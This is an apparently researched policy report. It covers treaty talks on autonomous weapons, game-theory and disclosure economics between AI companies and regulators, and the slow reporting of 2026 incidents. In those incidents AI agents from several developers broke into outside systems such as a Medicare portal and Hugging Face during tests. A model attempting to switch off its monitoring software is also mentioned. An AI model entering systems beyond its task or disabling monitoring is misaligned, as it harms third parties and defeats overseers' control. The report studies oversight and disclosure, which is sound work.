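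Many governments refused to sign the declaration. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. They may have expected critics at home or abroad to hold them to the text. If so, signing is some evidence that a government is cautious, because a less cautious one would be more reluctant to sign. But attendees also blamed tensions between the United States and Europe for some countries' hesitation, so refusing to sign is weak evidence of how a country intends to use AI.

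China has supported the general idea of international rules elsewhere. In November 2026 its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

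The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on such weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

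UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

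The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what a large majority wants. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries expressed support in Geneva for a treaty. Anews reports that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Opponents of binding rules argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. It already requires every military to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Russia has made this argument for years and has also objected that states do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. India has called binding rules premature. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate, in which case a broad ban could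 lead to more deaths.

Supporters reply that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, which makes it harder to obey the law and to decide who is responsible for a mistake. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to start negotiating before autonomous weapons become established in military practice.

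Existing law does not settle how much human control is enough. Two militaries could both believe they were obeying it, even if one required human approval for every strike and the other let its drones choose targets in areas it believed to be free of civilians. A new agreement could specify whether the second practice is acceptable. It would not have to ban all autonomous weapons, so the possibility that some would save lives is not a reason to reject all new rules.

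Supporters could also negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the leading military powers might not join. Many states did something similar in 1997, when they agreed outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main rivals can change the behavior of many countries, but it may not last among those that feel most threatened.

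### When can an unverified promise help?

The promises made so far are largely cheap talk. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, cheap talk can sometimes prevent an arms race, but these promises do not resemble the pattern of messages that makes this possible.

Promises can help in a simpler way if both sides want to be cautious but disagree about what caution means. In the earlier example, a military with a cost of caution of 0.5 needed to be 83 percent sure that its rival would be cautious. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that its rival intends to be cautious, but sees a 10 percent chance that a rival with that intention would still allow something it considers early deployment, such as giving an officer only ten seconds to check a target. Its confidence is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so it deploys early. If the two sides agreed on a minimum time for checking targets, its confidence would rise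 to 90 percent and it would be cautious.

Even a non-binding instrument from Geneva could help in this way if it defined human control precisely. But governments can also use a definition to avoid any real limit. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it had every feature on a list, including that nobody could stop it after launch. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would prohibit almost nothing they were likely to build.

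A promise can also make early deployment less attractive if voters, allies or a government's own officers would punish a breach. Suppose breaking a public promise lowers a military's payoff by 0.3, whatever its rival does. With *c* = 0.5, its trust threshold falls from 83 to 73 percent. With *c* = 1.2, the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma without the penalty, but the penalty makes caution worthwhile for a military that is at least 97 percent sure its rival will be cautious too.

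Others can punish a breach only if they learn of it. If the chance of that is only 10 percent, the expected penalty is 0.03. The threshold at *c* = 0.5 then falls only to 82 percent, and at *c* = 1.2 the prisoner's dilemma remains. Removing the approval step from drone software may leave no visible trace, so fear of exposure would do little to make anyone keep a promise not to remove it.

The Shenzhen understanding is weak because Bessent's descriptions leave unclear what the two sides have ruled out, and without a joint text either government could deny breaking its word. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is stronger because both governments published similar accounts of it and already had good reasons to keep it.

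An unverified promise cannot help when the government making it would rather deploy early whatever its rival does and faces no penalty for breaking its word. The promise can do harm if the other side believes it. A military with *c* = 0.5 will deploy early if it is 80 percent sure its rival will be cautious, but a promise might raise its confidence to 85 percent and persuade it to be cautious too. If the promise was false, the military gets a payoff of −0.5 instead of the 2 it would have got by also deploying early.

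Changes in each country's own military rules would be better evidence than another statement by its leaders. The American strategy of January 2026 did not specify when a person must approve a strike. If the Department of War published an order requiring human approval for particular kinds of attack, officers could cite it when pressed to move faster. China could publish a similar order. Neither country could be sure that the other's forces would obey, but commanders in both would find it harder to claim that they did not know the rule.

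## When does it pay a company to hide a problem from its regulator?

Suppose the company whose model tried to switch off its monitoring software must decide whether to tell the regulator. Two economists argued in 1981 that a company in this position gains nothing by staying silent, because the regulator will assume the worst.

### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples later, but he may be vague or say nothing. If he says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

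In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe, flawed or dangerous, and the company has tested it and knows which. The regulator allows a safe model 10 million users, a flawed one 2 million and a dangerous one none. If the regulator can't tell which kind the model is, it allows the average.

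If every company stayed silent, each would get 4 million users. A company with a safe model could get 10 million by publishing its results, so it would publish. The companies still silent would then have only flawed or dangerous models, so the regulator would allow each of them 1 million. A company with a flawed model could get 2 million by admitting the flaw, so it would publish too. Only companies with dangerous models would stay silent, and the regulator would allow them no users. Economists call this unraveling.

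Grossman chose to study a seller with a strong temptation to mislead, a monopolist whose customers will never deal with him again. He found that even this seller gains nothing by hiding his product's quality, so a law against lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary in such a market. But the argument requires that disclosure be free and easy to check, and that customers know the seller has something to disclose.

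### When the regulator cannot tell what the company knows

Milgrom noted that his result depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his explanations was that investors may not know whether the managers have the information.

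If nobody outside an AI company knows which tests it has run, a company that has found a danger can pass for one that hasn't tested. Suppose six of 12 companies have tested their models. Two found their models safe and published the results, two found flaws, and two found dangers. The last four stay silent, as do the six that haven't tested. The untested companies deserve 4 million users each on average, those with flawed models deserve 2 million each, and those with dangerous models deserve none. Outsiders can't tell the ten silent companies apart, so they treat each as deserving the average of 2.8 million. Even a company that knows its model is flawed therefore does better by staying silent.

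| Share of companies that have tested | Users allowed to a silent company | Tested companies that gain from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 million | Those with flawed or dangerous models |
| 90% | 1 million | Those with dangerous models |
| 100% | None | None |

Companies that haven't tested are worse off because the regulator suspects them of hiding something. They would like to prove that they have no results, but that is hard to do. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that no private auditor could certify that a company has no results. A government has a better chance of finding out whether it does, because it can demand documents and compel people to testify under oath.

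Even testimony may not settle the matter, because a witness who says he doesn't remember may be telling the truth. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear about ten years later.

Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from a list of the tests a company has run, even without the results, because it could treat a missing result as a bad sign.

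### When reporting costs less than hiding

A company that could pass for one with nothing to report may still come forward if it fears getting caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic theory of law enforcement. In the simplest version of the problem, let *r* be the company's cost of reporting, *q* the chance that the regulator will otherwise discover the problem, and *F* the penalty if it does. A company that cares only about money reports when

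*r* ≤ *q* × *F*

Suppose reporting a problem costs a company $0.5 million, the chance of discovery if it hides the problem is 0.1, and the penalty is $1 million. Hiding the problem then costs $0.1 million on average, so the company hides it. If the chance of discovery rises to 0.5, or the penalty rises to $5 million, the expected cost of hiding rises to $0.5 million, which is just enough to make the company report.

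California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any AI company its disclosure law covers. If reporting a problem would delay a release and cost the company $50 million in sales, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty *F* would have to be $500 million to offset the gain from hiding it. Lawsuits and lost customers could add far more to *F* than the fine does, but only if the problem becomes public.

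Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a smaller but certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. If hiding a violation costs $100,000 on average, a regulator could fine those who report it $90,000 and still discourage the violation almost as strongly. But the regulator controls only part of *r*, the company's cost of reporting. If bad publicity alone would cost the company $300,000, it would stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine.

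The company can also reduce *q* by fixing the fault quietly before anyone notices. Its own model becomes safer, but other companies with the same fault learn nothing from it.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

A company can avoid both the cost of reporting a problem and the penalty for hiding it by not looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure of test results, and find that firms always have more reason to test if they can keep bad results secret.

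In the example where half the companies have tested, a company that hasn't tested gets 2.8 million users. If it tests, it has a one-third chance of a safe result, which it will publish to get 10 million users. Otherwise it will stay silent and still get 2.8 million. Testing therefore gives it 5.2 million users on average, a gain of 2.4 million, so it will test unless the test costs more than those extra users are worth.

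Suppose the company must disclose any test result, and the regulator can enforce this. A company that reports nothing then must not have tested, so the regulator allows it 4 million users. A company that tests will get 10 million, 2 million or none, which also averages 4 million. Testing therefore brings no extra users on average, partly because the company can no longer hide bad results and partly because the regulator no longer suspects companies that haven't tested. If all companies stop testing, a dangerous model will get 4 million users instead of 2.8 million.

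This example exaggerates the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms that must disclose their test results still gain something from testing, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm gets half of what the information is worth to society. An AI company can also use a test to find and fix a fault before it causes an expensive accident.

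Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell when each one is. Shavell had concluded earlier, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), that sellers should have to disclose what they know, because in his model voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information. Overspending seems a smaller worry for AI safety tests, because extra tests can show engineers what to fix.

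A duty to disclose would not discourage testing if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, but regulators don't know enough to do this. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test whether the brakes work for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI regulator could require a company to check whether its model tries to switch off monitoring software, but the company would still decide how thoroughly to test.

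In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Consumers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't need to know the risk. This would not work for an AI disaster that killed many people or cost more than the company could pay.

### A repeated game between company and regulator

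A regulator and a company usually deal with each other for years, so each can respond to what the other has done. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models a firm that either complies or evades and an agency that is either flexible or strict. A flexible agency overlooks trivial violations and accepts other ways of achieving a rule's purpose, while a strict one enforces every rule to the letter.

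He illustrated the game with rough figures for pollution control in California. He based two of the four outcomes on real cases, one for a compliant firm under a flexible agency and one for an evasive firm under a strict agency. The other two outcomes are hypothetical.

| | The agency is flexible | The agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons (R) | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons (S) |
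| **The firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons (T) | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons (P) |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency is strict or flexible, and the agency cuts pollution by another 25 tons by being strict, whether or not the firm complies. If they met only once, the firm would evade and the agency would be strict, although both would do better if the firm complied and the agency were flexible.

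If they meet repeatedly, the agency can use a strategy called tit for tat. It starts out flexible, becomes strict after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Whether this works depends on *w*, the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. A firm that always complies gets R every time. A firm that always evades gets T once and P from then on. Complying is at least as good if

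*w* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Scholz's figures are easier to work with when rescaled to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, which leaves the game unchanged. A firm that evades then gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so *w* must be at least one half. The firm must also have no reason to alternate between evading and complying, which requires *w* to be at least (T − R) / (R − S). With S = −1, this minimum is also one half. If S were 0, it would be two-thirds, because the firm would lose less in the rounds when it complied under a strict agency.

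Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company in his time, which is high enough for lasting cooperation. But *w* also includes the chance of another round. If an AI company thinks its regulator has only a 60 percent chance of still having the same powers next year, *w* falls to 0.48. A company about to run out of money may care even less about next year.

Scholz also assumes that by the end of each round the agency knows whether the firm complied. An AI regulator often won't know. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of discovering evasion in any round, but will be strict forever once it does. With the same payoffs, *w* would have to be at least 0.91 to make the company comply. At *w* = 0.8, the regulator would need at least a 25 percent chance of discovering evasion in each round.

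Being strict with some firms can also persuade others to comply. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price-control agency during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would never obey. The other 75 percent would probably obey only if the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing.

### Why each side doubts the other

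In one of Scholz's California cases, a firm proposed to cut pollution by changing its production methods instead of installing the equipment the law required. The firm had to develop the new methods without formal approval, and the agency had to let it go ahead without knowing whether its estimates were accurate. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

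An AI company may fear that the regulator will punish it for disclosing a problem. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warned against rules that discourage voluntary reporting. He said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses because they feared that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). After a well-publicised disaster, an agency under public pressure may also crack down on every firm, including those that have cooperated.

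A confidential report can also leak to the press or to a competitor. A company that has criticised the government may worry that officials will use its report to retaliate, and the conflicting rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War do little to remove that worry. Even the possibility of retaliation gives a company more reason to hide a problem.

Reporting a problem can also cost a company more when its rivals stay silent. If three companies have the same fault and only one reports it, customers may think that company's model is the least safe. Suppose that reporting costs a company $500,000 if its rivals stay silent but only $50,000 if they report too, because customers then see that the fault is common. If hiding the fault costs $100,000 on average, the company will report only if it is at least 89 percent sure that its rivals will. This is an assurance game, in which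 companies that are willing to be honest with the regulator may still stay silent because they doubt that their rivals will report.

The regulator also has reasons for doubt, the first being that the company chooses which evidence to show. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can study only some of the seller's data, and the seller shows him the most favourable part. Suppose an AI model fails 40 percent of its safety tests. If the company runs 200 tests, it can expect about 120 passes and can easily send the regulator ten of them. If it runs only ten tests, the model has a 0.6 percent chance of passing them all. Ten passes are therefore strong evidence if they are the only results, but almost worthless if the company picked them from 200.

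Suppose a company runs 200 tests and gives its regulator only ten results, all passes. If the regulator knows how many tests there were, it can protect itself by assuming that the other 190 results are no better than the worst one it received. If the company doesn't say how many tests it ran, the regulator may take the ten passes for the whole record.

Regulators also depend on the companies they oversee to explain why a model behaved as it did, because the people who understand it best usually work for the company that built it. The regulator may also need the company's computers to repeat a test. Scholz cites a study in which many American workplace-safety inspectors said that a firm had fooled them at least once. These firms had cooperated before, so the inspectors had become less careful, and the firms took advantage of that.

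Long dependence can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, since officials may hope for jobs in the industry or hear its view of a risk so often that they adopt it. Capture might make a company less afraid to report a problem, but it also lowers the penalty for hiding one. If a friendly regulator would fine the company $100,000 for concealment instead of $1 million, the expected fine at a 10 percent chance of discovery would be $10,000.

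### Withholding without meaning to deceive

A company may have honest reasons to keep information to itself, such as protecting a training method that competitors could copy or prompts that would help someone use its model to build a weapon. It may also want to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, as legal privilege allows. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest, even when investors could verify it all. Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings.

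Trade secrecy can prevent unraveling even if the regulator knows that every company has tested its model. Suppose publishing the results would reveal a training method and hurt a company as much as losing 3 million users. A company with a safe model would still publish, because that would leave it with the equivalent of 7 million users. A company with a flawed model would stay silent to protect its method, because publishing would gain it only 2 million users. Its silence would also help companies with dangerous models, because the regulator would allow every silent company 1 million users.

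A company could avoid most of the harm from disclosing a problem by reporting it to the regulator in confidence, if the report didn't leak. It could also report the problem without revealing its method. For example, it could say that its model tried to switch off the monitoring software in 3 of 100 trials without explaining how it trained the model. Legal privilege is also a poor reason to hide the result itself, because in the United States it protects what clients and lawyers tell each other, not the underlying facts. Companies may still dispute what privilege covers if their lawyers ordered the tests.

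The regulator can also compare what the company publishes about the tests its model passed and the tests it failed. A company worried about trade secrets should be equally reluctant to publish the details of either. If it publishes the passes in full and mentions secrecy only when a model fails, it is probably trying to hide the failures. This comparison is less useful when the company cites security, because a successful attack on a model is more dangerous to publish than a failed one. But the company could still tell the regulator how often the attacks worked and how long its testers took to find them.

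## What has late or missing information done to AI oversight?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government found out almost three months later. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending, and it got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

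### The Medicare portal

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The first six dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those documents. These dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls in the early hours of 19 June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files |
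| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
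| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach. OpenAI had records of what the agent had done, but found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not. Services Australia had the information for the last five days.

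The agent needed no account or password, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly as it did, the portal would have been offline by mid-August.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Services Australia needed very little information to protect the portal. OpenAI's email described the flaw in a few sentences, and the agency could take the portal offline without knowing why the agent had behaved that way.

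OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The government was slow too. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office was first told nine days after OpenAI's email. On 19 September a minister's aide asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. An official replied that it had not, and that he would be happy to contact the institute the following week. Until then, the government's AI specialists had no chance to ask whether OpenAI's agents had entered other systems.

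The government had also failed to notice the breach. Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email.

The known damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The delay mainly left the portal open to other intruders, but it could have done far more harm if the portal had held patients' records.

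### How one discovery led to the others

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of another breach. In July, its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day.

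OpenAI then began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Anthropic, apparently prompted by the same attack, checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) dates Anthropic's public disclosure to 30 July.

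Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, told Google at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that this, too, followed the discovery of the Hugging Face attack. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal learned of them.

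| Case | Event | Company learned | Authority learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before the public | 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | Before the public | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September |

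In all four cases, the longest delay came before the company itself found out. A rule requiring companies to report quickly would therefore have shortened only part of the delay. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the other breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer. There may be more that nobody has found.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. But for about a week after the attack, OpenAI had no reason to contain those agents, and no authority could have asked it to.

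The organisations that Claude entered lost more time. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, which other intruders could also have used. The organisations could have fixed these weaknesses in the spring if anyone had told them.

Google said it saw no need for public disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's system. Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google notified authorities but does not specify which ones or when.

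That defence is reasonable if disclosure is only for the victims. But according to Irregular, the Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches in its tests all came from the same problem. A regulator with all four reports in late July could have asked all the developers that worked with Irregular to check their tests for it. Google also said nothing publicly for seven weeks, so American legislators, who had introduced two AI safety bills in July, did not know all the companies that had lost control of their models.

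Information about users can also come too late. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because the company had not alerted the authorities to a user who allegedly killed eight people there in February (Fortune (2026)). In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it had discovered the suspect's second ChatGPT account only after the suspect's name became public. It is unclear whether a warning would have prevented the killings. If companies reported every violent conversation, the police would also have to investigate many people who posed no danger.

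### What the European Commission learned

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). By October, however, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

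The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the European Union, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Commission depended on the companies for the answer, which could determine whether it has authority to act against them. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model is released, but a Commission official has argued that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

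Missing information was one reason for the slow response. Another was that the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August, after both disclosures. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests to AI developers to 29 August.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. But a Commission spokesperson quoted by Newsit said the Commission has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could start in December or January, about five months after the companies' disclosures.

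### What investors learn

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined how often these companies report AI incidents in their regulatory filings. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and found 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 that they could link to 21 listed American companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the next 12 months.

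| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related to what had happened. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, after its chatbot exposed private data, a company might warn that chatbots can make mistakes.

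Most of the seven incidents that investors could trace had cost a lot of money or led to legal action. Zillow, an American property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. But in their filings, companies described none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI, which produces text or images, had made errors.

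The exact division between the first two groups is uncertain because a second person, who independently classified a sample of the incidents, disagreed about all three legal-consequence cases. Depending on how those cases are resolved, investors could trace five to seven of the 307 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing their search had missed.

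These figures omit incidents that stayed hidden, because the database depends on media coverage. When Chincholikar and Chawla copied the database on 27 July, Google's Gemini had already broken into three companies, but the press did not yet know. Even without these break-ins, Google's owner, Alphabet, had more incidents in their sample than any other company. The sample also excludes private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

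The true disclosure rate could be lower than the measured one, since a company has less reason to describe a failure that nobody has heard about. But some filings may describe incidents that the press ignored, so the true rate could also be higher.

An incident missing from a securities filing is not evidence that a company broke the law. A chatbot's false answer may hurt someone without affecting the value of a trillion-dollar company. Filings are therefore a poor source of information about incidents for an AI regulator, even when companies follow the rules.

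The preprint *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one, to check whether the companies had at least warned investors about the type of risk involved. For half the incidents, neither the earlier nor the later filings mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news.

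In one of these cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80 percent. Alphabet did not mention such a risk in its filings before or after. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to classify the incidents and filings. The main model's labels closely matched a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages.

General warnings about AI have become much more common. The share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies had become more likely to disclose actual incidents.

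Better disclosure might also prevent some harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies face no similar pressure over incidents that outsiders never learn about.

### How much do AI companies publish?

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI companies on what they publish about their main models. Each company can earn up to 100 points, one for each item it discloses adequately. The items include where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used, how it tested the model and how people use it.

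The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models after release, and what effects that use had.

Companies may not have become as much more secretive as the fall suggests, because the researchers had also added new items on data, use and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, an average of 40 means that a typical company left out most of what the researchers looked for.

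A high score on the index would not have been much protection against the breaches of 2026, because companies earn points for publishing information, not for finding problems. A company could publish a detailed account of its safety tests without anyone having read the records on its computers that showed its agents breaking into websites.

### What can legislatures and auditors see of military AI?

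Militaries have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If an enemy knew how a drone's software recognised a troop carrier, it could disguise its vehicles. Oversight then depends on the few people outside the military who are allowed to see classified information.

A US law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress's defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The committees also receive reports on most special access programmes, whose secrets have extra protection. But the defence secretary can waive the normal reports for the most sensitive programmes. In that case, only eight of the 535 members of Congress receive the information, namely the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees.

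A legislator who learns of a fault in this way cannot describe it in public or ask an outside engineer whether the military's explanation makes sense. Most other legislators would have to vote on the programme's budget without knowing about the fault.

Auditors also need to know that a system exists before they can examine it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that an early Pentagon inventory listed at least 685 AI projects. The inventory left out classified projects, so anyone who used it to decide what to examine would have missed the systems that were hardest for outsiders to see. Committees may have reviewed some of those projects separately, but the public cannot tell how many or how thoroughly.

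Outsiders are also less likely to discover a secret system's mistakes by accident. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, even though it had no access to OpenAI's records. If a drone's classified software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, survivors will know about the strike but probably not that software chose the target. The military's own testers may be the only people who can find the fault, and the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its independent test office in 2025.

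### How much can voluntary disclosure do?

OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the government had not noticed and might never have found. That report is better evidence of the company's willingness to report than its disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI had also become faster at reporting hacks. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, the email came 83 days after the breach.

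Finding older incidents takes longer. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Australia cannot confirm this unless it or a third party examines the transcripts.

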